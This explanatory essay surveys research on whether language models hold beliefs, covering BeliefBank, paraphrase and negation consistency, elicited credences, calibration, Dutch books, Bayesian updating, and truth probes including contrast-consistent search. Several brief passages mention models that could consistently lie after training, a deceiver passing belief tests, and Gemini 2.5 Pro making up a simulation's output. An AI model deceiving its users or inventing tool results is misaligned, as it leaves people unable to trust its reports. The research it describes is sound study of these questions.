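BeliefBank uses a model called Macaw, which answers yes-or-no questions and gives each answer a confidence between 0 and 1. BeliefBank stores each answer as a sentence with a label and a weight, for example "a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9. It also contains rules, such as that a dog has a tail or that nothing is both a bird and a fish, which the researchers drew from existing databases of words and common knowledge. Each rule has a weight, which is the penalty for breaking it. After every batch of questions, a program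 called a constraint solver finds the set of true and false labels with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for changing one of the model's answers is that answer's weight, so the solver changes answers only where this adds a smaller penalty than leaving the conflict in place.

In an example with invented weights, a model answers that a swallow is a bird (0.9) and that a swallow has gills (0.6), but a rule says that no bird has gills (0.8). Keeping both answers breaks the rule, which carries a penalty of 0.8. The penalty is 0.9 for giving up "is a bird", 1.5 for giving up both answers, and only 0.6 for giving up "has gills", so the solver changes that last answer to false.

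The result depends on how much weight the model's answers have relative to the rules. Kassner and colleagues multiply all the model's confidences by a single factor, set using separate data. With a factor of 1.5, the penalty for dropping the answer about gills would be 0.9, so the solver would leave the contradiction in place, at a penalty of 0.8. Other rules can also affect the result. When Macaw answered that a pine was both a plant and a vertebrate, the solver dropped "vertebrate", because dropping "plant" would have created new conflicts with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree.

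BeliefBank also adds stored beliefs to the context of later questions. For each question, it selects the three stored beliefs that would conflict most with one answer or the other. The model said yes when the researchers asked whether swallows have gills, but no when they put "Swallows are not fish" in front of the question.

The researchers tested the system on 12,525 simple claims about 85 animals and plants, with 2,612 rules. They measured accuracy with an F1 score, which combines the share of the system's "true" labels that are correct with the share of true claims it labels as true. Their consistency score is the share of rules the system follows, among those whose condition it believes. Unlike entailment accuracy, this score also covers what follows from a false belief.

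| System | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| With random beliefs about the same animal or plant as context | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| With the most relevant beliefs as context | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| With the solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| With the solver and relevant beliefs | 86.6 | 97.0 |

The solver's gain in consistency is expected, because the score uses the same rules that the solver enforces. The solver also improved accuracy. Macaw, like RoBERTa-base, said yes too often. It affirmed about 98% of the true claims, but only about 54% of the claims it affirmed were true, and one of the false ones was "A poodle is a bathroom". A rule that two things exclude each other removes this kind of error. The rules also contain facts about the world that people had checked, so some of the improvement probably came from the rules themselves rather than from agreement among Macaw's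 answers.

Enforcing consistency sometimes turned correct answers into wrong ones. Macaw correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but it also affirmed that rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules linked such features to being a cat. The combined weight of these rules led the solver to conclude that a rat is a cat. Wrong answers in the context also caused errors. The model affirmed that a poodle is a dog when asked without any context, but denied it after being given "A poodle is not a mammal".

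BeliefBank as a whole treats swallows as having no gills, but Macaw, the model inside it, would still say they do if asked directly. The experiment is good evidence that one can build a consistent believer, in a weak sense, around an inconsistent model, but it doesn't establish what the model itself believes.

Later researchers have tried to rely less on handwritten rules or to move the rules into the model. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes ConCoRD, a 2022 successor to BeliefBank that generates several candidate answers to each question and uses a model of entailment to find the ones that conflict. LoCo-LMs, which *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) discusses, are instead trained to give high probability to answers that obey a set of logical constraints, which, if it works, makes the model itself more consistent.

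In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) describe a system similar to BeliefBank. They gave open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B a "case file" of facts and rules, then asked several related questions about it. For each question, the model had to say whether the file proved a statement, disproved it or left it "unknown". A solver checked whether the answers could all be true together and, if not, identified the conflicting ones for the model to revise. The share of answer sets without a contradiction rose from 0.56 to 0.94. Answering "unknown" more often would also have reduced contradictions, but the share of such answers hardly changed.

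Accuracy on single questions stayed about the same, whereas BeliefBank had raised it substantially. When answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which, so a model may resolve it by giving up a true answer. Making answers consistent can even reduce accuracy. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a language model told to make a set of probability forecasts consistent satisfied every constraint, but the forecasts' error score became 3.98% worse.

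### How far the failures persist

Current models handle implications far better than RoBERTa-base did. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 questions and four logical or grammatical variants of each. One question gives the rule that rain makes the ground wet, adds that it is raining, and asks about the ground. The contrapositive version changes the rule to "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining" and keeps the rest. GPT-5.4 answered both the original and the contrapositive correctly in 93.8% of cases. o4-mini, a model trained for reasoning, did so in 98.6%, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in 72.4%.

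These figures are not directly comparable with the 16.5% from 2021. Many of Gu and Chen's questions state the rule in the prompt, so a model can answer them by reasoning from the context, whatever it learned about rain in training. Gu and Chen also count a pair as consistent only if both answers are right, whereas Hase's contrapositive score measures how often a model's other answer fits a mistake it has made. A model that is nearly always right will do well on Gu and Chen's test, but its score won't show how it behaves when it is wrong.

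Some of the questions do rely on stored facts, such as whether cats are mammals, but add layers of negation. One version puts two negations in front of the claim, and another three. GPT-5.4 got all five versions right for only half of these questions with its reasoning mode off, but for 94% with it on. The model probably lost track of the negations, as many people would, rather than being unsure of the facts, and working through the question step by step helped. Reasoning had the opposite effect on another group of questions, about "all" and "some". GPT-5.4 became so cautious that it answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times in 250, wrongly every time, and the share of questions for which it got every version right fell from 92% to 20%.

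Even a single negation can make models contradict themselves. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* cites an example from earlier work in which Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?" The second question is a poor test, because in ordinary English it can suggest that an albatross is an organism. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) avoid this ambiguity by asking for a name. After a model has correctly named Madrid as the capital of Spain, they ask "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any other city would be a correct answer. Averaged over several datasets, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. The range across all eight models was 37% to 71%.

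If a model answers "Madrid" both to a question about Spain's capital and to its negation, it has, taken literally, contradicted itself. But the open models that Yoon and colleagues tested repeated their answer more often when they were more confident of the original one. With paraphrases, the pattern was reversed, and BART-base was more consistent on the facts it knew. If the contradictions came from uncertainty about the facts, one would expect confidence to make models more consistent in both tests.

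Yoon and colleagues traced the computation in four of the open models and found a more likely cause. People seem to process such a question by first thinking of Madrid and then excluding it. The models instead weaken the retrieval of "Madrid" and strengthen a favoured alternative of the same kind, such as "Paris". When "Madrid" has a lot of support, the weakening isn't enough, and the model still answers "Madrid". On this account, the repeated answer is a failure to handle the word "not" and is weak evidence about whether the model believes that Madrid is the capital. An assistant might also be right to suspect a typing error, since people rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain.

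Sensitivity to paraphrase is harder to explain away. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models. The newest were GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. One of the 13, GPT-4.1-mini, wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers filtered out any that changed the meaning. People then checked a sample of about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the two questions asked exactly the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases. The researchers also switched off random token selection, so that differences in the answers came from the wording.

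On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-4.1 was right 38.3% of the time with the original wording and 38.4% of the time when scored on its most common result across all wordings. Yet for 29.7% of the questions, its results differed between wordings. An ordinary accuracy score would not show these differences because the gains and losses cancelled out. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four systems for reading pathology slides, which changed between 8% and 23% of their answers when the questions were paraphrased, with no detectable change in accuracy.

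The 29.7% is not comparable with the pairwise scores from 2021, because a question counts as unstable if even one wording gives a different result, so the figure tends to rise with the number of wordings. Results are compared only by grade, which is correct, incorrect or not attempted. A question therefore counts as unstable if the model gives the right name for one wording and "I don't know" for another, although those answers don't contradict each other. If the model gives two different wrong names, the question counts as stable.

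Faghih and colleagues found that when models failed a question, they often answered at least one rewording of it correctly. They take this to mean that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably retrieve it, which would fit Schwitzgebel's in-between cases of belief. Luck is another possibility, since several wordings give a model several chances. The researchers also had models write their own paraphrases before answering, to help with retrieval, and six of seven then got more questions right. Much of the change in GPT-3.5 came from answering more often, since its correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% while its wrong ones rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

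Larger models in the Qwen 3 family were more consistent, as were models with reasoning switched on. But consistency is not always a sign of knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B gave conflicting results for only 4.2% of SimpleQA questions, far fewer than GPT-4.1, but it declined to answer about 95% of the time. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) likewise reports that the models with the most stable answers were often among the less accurate ones. A model that always picks the first option on a multiple-choice test also gives perfectly stable answers if the options stay in the same order.

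### Consistent lies and inconsistent people

None of these scores measures whether a model believes what it says. A press officer who has learned her company's account of an accident will give it however a journalist words the question. She will affirm what follows from it and deny what conflicts with it, and if she is good at her job, she will do this more reliably than an honest witness who is trying to remember. A language model could do the same if a developer trained it to deny something, or if a user asked it to play a character who thinks vipers have no backbones. Such a model could pass tests of paraphrase, entailment and contrapositive, and running its answers through BeliefBank would only remove inconsistencies that might have revealed the problem. A false story is harder to keep up when the questions cover more distant consequences, so a broad test is more demanding than a narrow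 one, but a capable enough liar could pass a broad test too.

Inconsistent answers don't always show that a belief is missing. Someone may know that whales are mammals and that mammals have hair, and still say no when asked whether whales have hair. We would normally say that she believes both claims but hasn't put them together. We should say the same of a language model that makes this mistake, but not of one whose answer changes with every rewording.

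## Inferring beliefs from stated probabilities and decisions

A model that answers yes to one wording of a question and no to another may be close to undecided. If rewording the question moves the model's credence in a claim from 0.52 to 0.48, a yes-or-no test records a contradiction, although the model's view has hardly changed. Credences would show how small the change was, but researchers first need a way to measure them.

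### Three ways to get a credence

An experimenter with access to a model's token probabilities can compare the probabilities of "True" and "False", which gave a credence of 0.80 in the viper example. The result depends partly on factors unrelated to the claim being tested. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) explains that a model has no single probability for an answer, because it spreads the probability over several ways of writing it, such as "True", "true" and "Yes". The model may also favour one label over another whatever the question, and the first token can point to a different answer from the one the model would write out in full. Asking the question many times and counting the answers avoids some of these problems, but takes many more runs.

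*Are language models rational?* (2024) raises the more basic objection that token probabilities are not probabilities of propositions and do not correspond to the strength of a belief. The first claim is right, since 0.60 was the probability that the next token would be "True". The numbers might still carry information about what a model believes, which one can test by checking whether they predict what else the model says and does.

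Asking the model to state a probability is easier, but its answer may not match its token probabilities. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that finetuning could teach a model to state distorted probabilities while basing its decisions on other quantities.

One can also infer a credence from which bets a model accepts. Suppose a bet wins 2 points if a patient has kidney disease and loses 1 point if he doesn't. A model with credence p in the disease expects to gain 2p − (1 − p) points, which is positive if p is above 1/3. If the bet wins r points instead of 2, the threshold is 1/(r + 1), which is 1/5 when r is 4. A model that accepts the 4-point bet but declines the 2-point bet should have a credence between 1/5 and 1/3. This assumes that the model chooses bets to maximize its expected points. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that payments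 could motivate a model at all, though a model may still follow an instruction to act as if they did.

### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims to which she gives a credence of 0.8 are true, and likewise for every other credence. If a model gives 0.8 to ten claims and only five are true, it is overconfident on those ten. A well-calibrated forecast can still be useless. About 18% of the patients in Smolin and Wilder's test data had kidney disease, so a model that gave every patient an 18% probability of having it would have been almost perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding whom to screen.

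In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) list several early studies that scored models' confidence against outcomes. One of the best known, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath and colleagues (2022), has a fairly optimistic title. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) reported that ChatGPT was still overconfident, although its token probabilities fell very low on questions about unfamiliar subjects.

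*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) makes a closely related comparison for recent models, using problems with exact true probabilities. In one kind of problem, a model reads several sources' reports about a claim, along with each source's past accuracy, and says how likely the claim is. Potash measured errors in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). GPT-6.1 Sol was off by 0.34 on average and Claude Opus 5.5 by 0.38, which is eight or nine percentage points if the true probability is 50%. Gemini 3.8 Flash was off by 0.73, or about 17 points. This is a stricter test than calibration, in which a credence that is too high for one claim can cancel out one that is too low for another.

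Neither test measures belief, because people can sincerely hold badly calibrated credences, and a model could produce well-calibrated probabilities that have no effect on its decisions. Finding out whether a stated probability expresses a belief requires comparing it with the model's other responses.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder made this comparison with nine models, giving each 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey and considers whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf, and considers whether a particular player is the werewolf. In the third, it reads about a social-science experiment and predicts which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

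For each case, the model answered 16 prompts in separate conversations:

| Prompts | Task | Kidney-disease version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State a probability | Give a number between 0 and 1 |
| 1 | Choose one of five ranges | For example, "7.49% to less than 13.02%" |
| 1 | Choose one of five descriptions | From "Very unlikely" to "Very likely" |
| 1 | Make a plain decision | Recommend screening or not |
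| 4 | Decide with a given threshold | Screen if the probability is at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3% |
| 4 | Decide with given costs | Missing a sick patient is 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as bad as screening a healthy one |
| 4 | Accept or decline a bet | Win 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if he is sick, lose 1 if he isn't |

The last three groups match because someone who maximises expected points would make the same decision with a threshold of 20%, a cost ratio of 4 or a bet that wins 4 points.

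Smolin and Wilder then suppose that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief that the patient is sick, that the player is the werewolf, or that the first condition did better. For a yes-or-no decision, they assume that

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β logit(z)

where a = 1 means a decision such as "screen", and logit(z) is the log-odds of z, ln(z/(1 − z)). They estimate α and β separately for each decision, and require β to be positive, so that a higher z always makes screening more likely. They treat the probability that the model states as a noisy measurement of z.

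With the invented values α = −1.4 and β = 2, the right-hand side is zero when logit(z) is 0.7, or z is about 0.67. The model is then equally likely to screen and not to screen. If z is 0.8, logit(z) is about 1.39, the right-hand side is about 1.37, and the chance of screening is 80%. If z is 0.5, the chance is 20%. With α = −7 and β = 10, the switching point stays at 0.67, but the model screens 99.9% of the time at 0.8 and almost never at 0.5. The weaker models behaved more like the first example, with a gradual and noisy rise, while the strongest came closer to a sharp threshold.

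The restrictions on the formula matter because without them a single number could encode any behavior. Wilder points out in the blog post *do llms have beliefs* that one can explain any behavior by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences. Smolin and Wilder also tried a more flexible curve and a version with two hidden numbers for each case, but neither predicted the models' answers noticeably better.

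They estimated α and β on some of the cases and tested the predictions on others. For each new case, they inferred z from the three probability questions alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then did the reverse, inferring z from the decisions to predict the probability answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5, and predictions for highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. The predictions also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in these models' answers (R²). Both measures tended to rise with the models' general ability and were much lower for less capable models.

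A harder test asked whether the predictions carry over to kinds of decision that the formula had never been fitted to. For this, Smolin and Wilder used one α and one β for thresholds, costs and bets together:

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here τ is the threshold that the instructions imply. A model that followed its instructions perfectly would have α = 0 and switch exactly where z equals τ. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of the three framings and used it to predict the third. They then tested it on new domains in the same way, and finally changed the framing and domain together. For example, a formula fitted to screening decisions with thresholds and costs might be used to predict a model's bets about werewolves. For the most capable models, concordance remained close to 1 and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Predictions for the weaker models lost considerably more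 accuracy.

The stated probability was a good measure of z. In the best models, it alone gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive power that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers together. In weak models it gave much less. Weaker models also switched at different values of z depending on the framing, and often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. Such a model might give an event a 60% chance and still decline a bet on it at 2:1. Smolin and Wilder suggest that it may have a degree of belief but translate it into numbers and choices on inconsistent scales. It could also be risk-averse.

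### How a credence moves during reasoning

All 16 prompts asked for reasoning before the answer, which leaves open whether the model has a credence before it starts or forms one while reasoning. For each of 30 cases per domain, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning without asking for a number. They then added a request for a probability to each piece and ran it five times, which produced 750 answers per model and domain.

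Typically, about half of the variation in the model's answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning it was continuing. If one piece focused on how quiet Jamie was and another on Jamie's vote against a known werewolf, the five numbers given after each would tend to cluster around different values. The model's credence therefore depends partly on the reasoning and is not completely fixed by the weights beforehand.

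### What z might be

Every prompt about a patient contains the same profile. A model that used the patient's age, blood pressure and diabetes to work out each response separately would also give answers that rise and fall together, and a single z would describe them well. The experiment doesn't distinguish such a model from one that forms a single estimate and uses it everywhere. The difference may not matter to an interpretationist, but a representationalist would want to find the estimate inside the model. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

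The method also covers only questions with two possible answers and decisions made in a single step. Many beliefs are about more than two alternatives, and a coding agent acts on its beliefs over hundreds of steps. The method also needs the model to be uncertain. If a model were sure that every snake on a list was a vertebrate, z would be close to 1 for all of them, and there would be no order to test the predictions against.

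### Decisions that don't fit the stated belief

Earlier experiments found much less agreement between what models say and what they do. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for credences on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed the models the market's probability and let them bet. A model that gives an event a 70% chance should bet that it will happen if the market's probability is 50%. No model bet in line with its credence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against theirs more often than not. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so they seem to have understood the task.

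One possible explanation is that the prompt described the market as fair, which gave the models a reason to move their credences towards the market's. This would explain small bets or none, but not bets on the opposite side. The models' age is probably also part of the explanation, since the gap between framings shrank so much in Smolin and Wilder's strongest models.

Yamin and colleagues looked for a subtler mismatch. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses the disease in only one group. If the 30% reflects all the information the model used, the disease should be equally common in both groups. If it is more common in the diagnosed group, the model's decision used information that its stated probability left out. The researchers tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks and found some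 unreported information in all 16 combinations. Most of the effects were small. Adding a model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by 15% for Llama.

Yamin and colleagues' second test checked whether choices shift in the right direction as the stated probability rises. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, one clearly failed, and the rest were inconclusive. They prove that answers and decisions pass both tests exactly when some roughly rational agent with those credences could have produced them. This holds whatever the agent wants, so the experimenter doesn't have to guess a model's goals. But a capable enough deceiver could pass these tests, as it could pass tests of consistency.

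### Probabilities that break the rules

Credences can also conflict with one another. In an example from Filbry and colleagues, exactly one of A and B will happen, and someone gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.5. If she pays 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if A happens and 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if B happens, she spends 1.10 and is certain to get back only 1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Credences allow a Dutch book if and only if they break the axioms of probability. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that models' judgments often broke the rules of probability, with systematic deviations similar to people's.

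Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used this idea in *Dutch Books for Language Models* to measure how incoherent a model's probabilities are. They asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock, with each question in a separate conversation, and calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee at the model's prices. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return in the range just below zero, 0.3833 to one in the range just above it, and 0.8167 to a return in either range. A bettor could buy separate bets on the two ranges for a total of 0.7833 and sell a bet on the combined range for 0.8167. The payouts cancel, so the bettor makes 0.0334 whatever the return is.

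With total stakes limited to 1, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, about a hundred times as much. The models' accuracy varied far less, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase a model's incoherence tenfold.

Some violations have almost disappeared. According to *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never rated "A and B" as more likely than A alone, a well-known human error. But in 29% of the tests where a probability should have risen or fallen steadily as some quantity increased, the model's probability moved the wrong way.

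A model's coherence also depends on whether it can see its earlier answers. When Filbry and colleagues asked for related forecasts in separate conversations, models broke coherence rules in over half of the scenarios for nearly every combination of model and rule. When the same questions came in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. The models can evidently apply the rules to make a new answer consistent with earlier ones, but it is much less clear that they had a single set of credences before they were asked.

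Potash's problems supply all the relevant information in the prompt, and the best models were nearly coherent on them even in separate conversations. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a source being careful, and a claim is 0.9 likely to be true if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless, all by the model's own estimates. The model should then give the claim an overall probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. When asked directly, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that differed from those calculated this way by less than two percentage points on average.

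Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from judgments that really conflict. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would remove much of it. More of Gemini's gap remained under every wording. In all seven models, larger gaps accompanied larger errors, so a user can treat an inconsistency as a sign of a bad estimate even if nobody knows the right one.

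These results conflict less with Smolin and Wilder's than they seem to. Smolin and Wilder ask about one event per case and test mainly whether the answers rise and fall together. A model could overstate every probability by 10%, so that "sick" and "not sick" add up to 1.1, and still rank the patients perfectly. Yamin and colleagues similarly found that models that did well on their decision tests did not necessarily follow the rules of probability. The strongest models seem fairly reliable at judging which cases are more likely, but less reliable at turning those judgments into consistent probabilities.

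### Changing credences in response to evidence

Bayes' rule determines how a credence should change with new evidence. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of diabetes and then sees a test result that it thinks 60% of diabetics and 20% of other people would have. Its new credence should be

(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.56

Pal and colleagues showed models some of a patient's measurements, asked for a diagnosis, then revealed the rest and asked again. They compared each model's second credence with the one implied by its first credence and its estimates of how likely the new measurements were. The typical mismatch was about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most models' credences predicted the real diagnosis less well after the models had seen all the measurements. But the researchers told the models to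 answer with only a single letter and read the credences from the token probabilities for that letter, so the models had little opportunity to reason before answering.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models updated their beliefs more consistently with the theorem. It tested models from five families that had been pre-trained but not trained further as assistants.

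The game Twenty Questions is a convenient test of belief updating because each answer rules out some possibilities. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* tracked the probability that a model gave to the correct solution after each turn. Models from the Qwen3 family had trouble updating, even when the researchers controlled for question quality. Finetuning taught models to update coherently if they could not already do so.

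Filbry and colleagues also used Twenty Questions, with animals, and calculated what a model's credences should be from its own judgments about how well each animal fits each answer. Without reasoning, the models' credences soon departed from this standard, but with reasoning, Gemma 4 31B's remained mostly consistent for up to ten questions. In a second task, about identifying invented proteins, the prompt gave all the necessary probabilities, and the results from models with reasoning were almost exactly right. When a harder version required a computer simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes made up the simulation's output, but it did well once it could run code. The protein task shows that models can apply Bayes' rule to numbers in the prompt, whereas the animal game comes closer to testing their own credences.

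Models can perform better when they depart from Bayes' rule. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to use evidence. Some were nearly Bayesian. Others seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb, and these often performed better. The paper concludes that the models' starting probabilities are wrong. Applying Bayes' rule exactly carries such errors into the result, while a rule of thumb may partly correct them.

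Credences also shouldn't change without new evidence. A model's own guess is not new evidence, so repeating it shouldn't change the model's credence on average. In *From Drift to Coherence*, models answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, and their credences drifted during the early rounds.

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, a model played Twenty Questions as the player who secretly chooses something and answers the user's questions about it. Its choice tended to change during the game. The model may never have settled on anything, so this isn't necessarily cheating, as it would be for a person. The transcript doesn't record the choice, so the model has to carry it in its activations or work out a new one that fits the answers so far. Claude's plan to end a line of a poem with "rabbit" lasted from one word to the next, but a choice in this game has to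 last through many turns.

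## Reading beliefs from a model's activations

A belief that a model doesn't state may still leave a trace in its activations, like the secret choice in Twenty Questions. So researchers have tried to read beliefs directly from the activations, mostly with probes.

### Probes trained on labelled statements

The simplest kind is a linear probe. An experimenter runs the model on a statement and records the activations of one layer at one token, which gives a list of several thousand numbers, a. The probe multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1:

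p = σ(θ · a + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here θ is the list of the probe's weights. Suppose the layer had only two numbers, and the probe had θ = (1, −0.5) and b = 0. If the activations for "A viper is a vertebrate" were (2, 1), the total would be 1.5 and the output 0.82. If the activations for "A viper is a mollusc" were (−1, 1), the total would be −1.5 and the output 0.18. During training, an algorithm adjusts θ and b until the outputs are close to 1 for statements people have labelled true and close to 0 for those labelled false. The language model's own weights don't change.

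The activations are the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and θ is a direction in that space. The probe measures how far along θ the point lies. If the points for true statements consistently lie further along θ than those for false ones, researchers call θ a truth direction.

The choice of token matters because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The earth is round", only the activations at "round" can reflect the whole sentence. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) therefore read the activations at the last word, in one of the last layers. Later researchers have mostly found that layers nearer the middle work better.

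Levinstein and Herrmann, the philosophers who later proposed the four conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, were checking a result by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. Azaria and Mitchell had collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Alan Turing invented the power loom" (false). They trained probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth, to see whether the probes had learned something about truth in general. Their probes were small neural networks rather than linear probes, but the procedure was otherwise the same. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated it on LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta, and added a seventh set of statements about capitals. Their probes of the last layer classified 72% of the statements about animals and 87% of those about cities correctly, where guessing would get 50%. They reported the best of ten probes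 each time, which probably inflates the scores a little.

Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes that had classified 81% to 83% of the scientific facts correctly got only 37% to 41% of the negated ones right, which is worse than guessing. A probe unaffected by the word "not" would have scored 17% to 19%, so the negation apparently changed these probes' outputs, but not reliably. Levinstein and Herrmann next trained new probes on all seven sets of affirmative statements, including the facts whose negations were in the test, plus 550 negated statements about companies. The new probes got 53% to 60% of the negated facts right.

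### What the labels leave open

The failure on negation illustrates a familiar problem in machine learning. If every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can learn to tell grass from sand, and will then call a cow on a beach a camel. Levinstein and Herrmann's first probes could have learned to detect "true and contains no negation", and would have scored just as well on the original statements. Adding negated statements to the training set rules out that property, but not "true and in the style of Wikipedia" or "true and socially acceptable to assert". An experimenter can't rule out every such property, because she needs training statements that she can label with confidence. That excludes "We are morally responsible for our choices" and disputed claims about the minimum wage, though she might most want to know what the model believes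 about claims like these.

Another problem is that the probe is trained to match the facts, whatever the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. Her forecasts are excellent and depend entirely on information from him, but they aren't his beliefs, since he buys shares according to his own predictions. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding holds that a pattern of activations represents a property only if, among other things, it can also misrepresent it. A pattern that represents belief must therefore sometimes mark a falsehood as true, when the model is mistaken. Training on labels that are always correct makes the probe less likely to find such a pattern. In practice, experimenters choose facts that the model almost certainly knows, where truth and belief should coincide, and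 hope that the probe will follow the model's belief where the two differ.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to find a truth direction without labels. They were worried about a future in which models answer questions that people can't check. A model that imitates people will repeat their mistakes, and a model trained on human ratings may learn to make errors that the raters don't notice. Nobody could supply reliable labels in that situation, so their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies instead on the fact that "Yes" and "No" can't both be correct answers to the same question.

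For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the experimenter writes one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", and records the model's activations for both. The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is the last word, which says nothing about truth. To remove it, she calculates the average activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts them from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. This step is called normalisation. She then trains a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true, p_yes or p_no, by minimising

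(p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

averaged over all the questions. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that won't commit itself, since it is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is near zero.

| p_yes | p_no | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
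| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Both terms are necessary. A probe trained with only the first could get a perfect score by answering 0.5 to everything, and one trained with only the second could do so by answering 0 to everything. To answer a question, the probe averages p_yes and 1 − p_no. If p_yes is 0.9 and p_no is 0.2, the average is 0.85, so the answer is yes.

The probe's outputs are not credences, because its loss favours extreme values even when the model is quite unsure. A probe that gives 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, and giving 0.99 and 0.01 instead reduces the loss to 0.0001. The method also sorts answers into two groups without identifying which group is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, so a probe couldn't score below 50%.

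"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six models, all small and old by current standards, and ten sets of tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The averages leave out one model that had already trained on most of the tasks. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that they said yes and no equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on the correct labels was right 83.7% of the time. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt as the accuracy of the models' own answers did.

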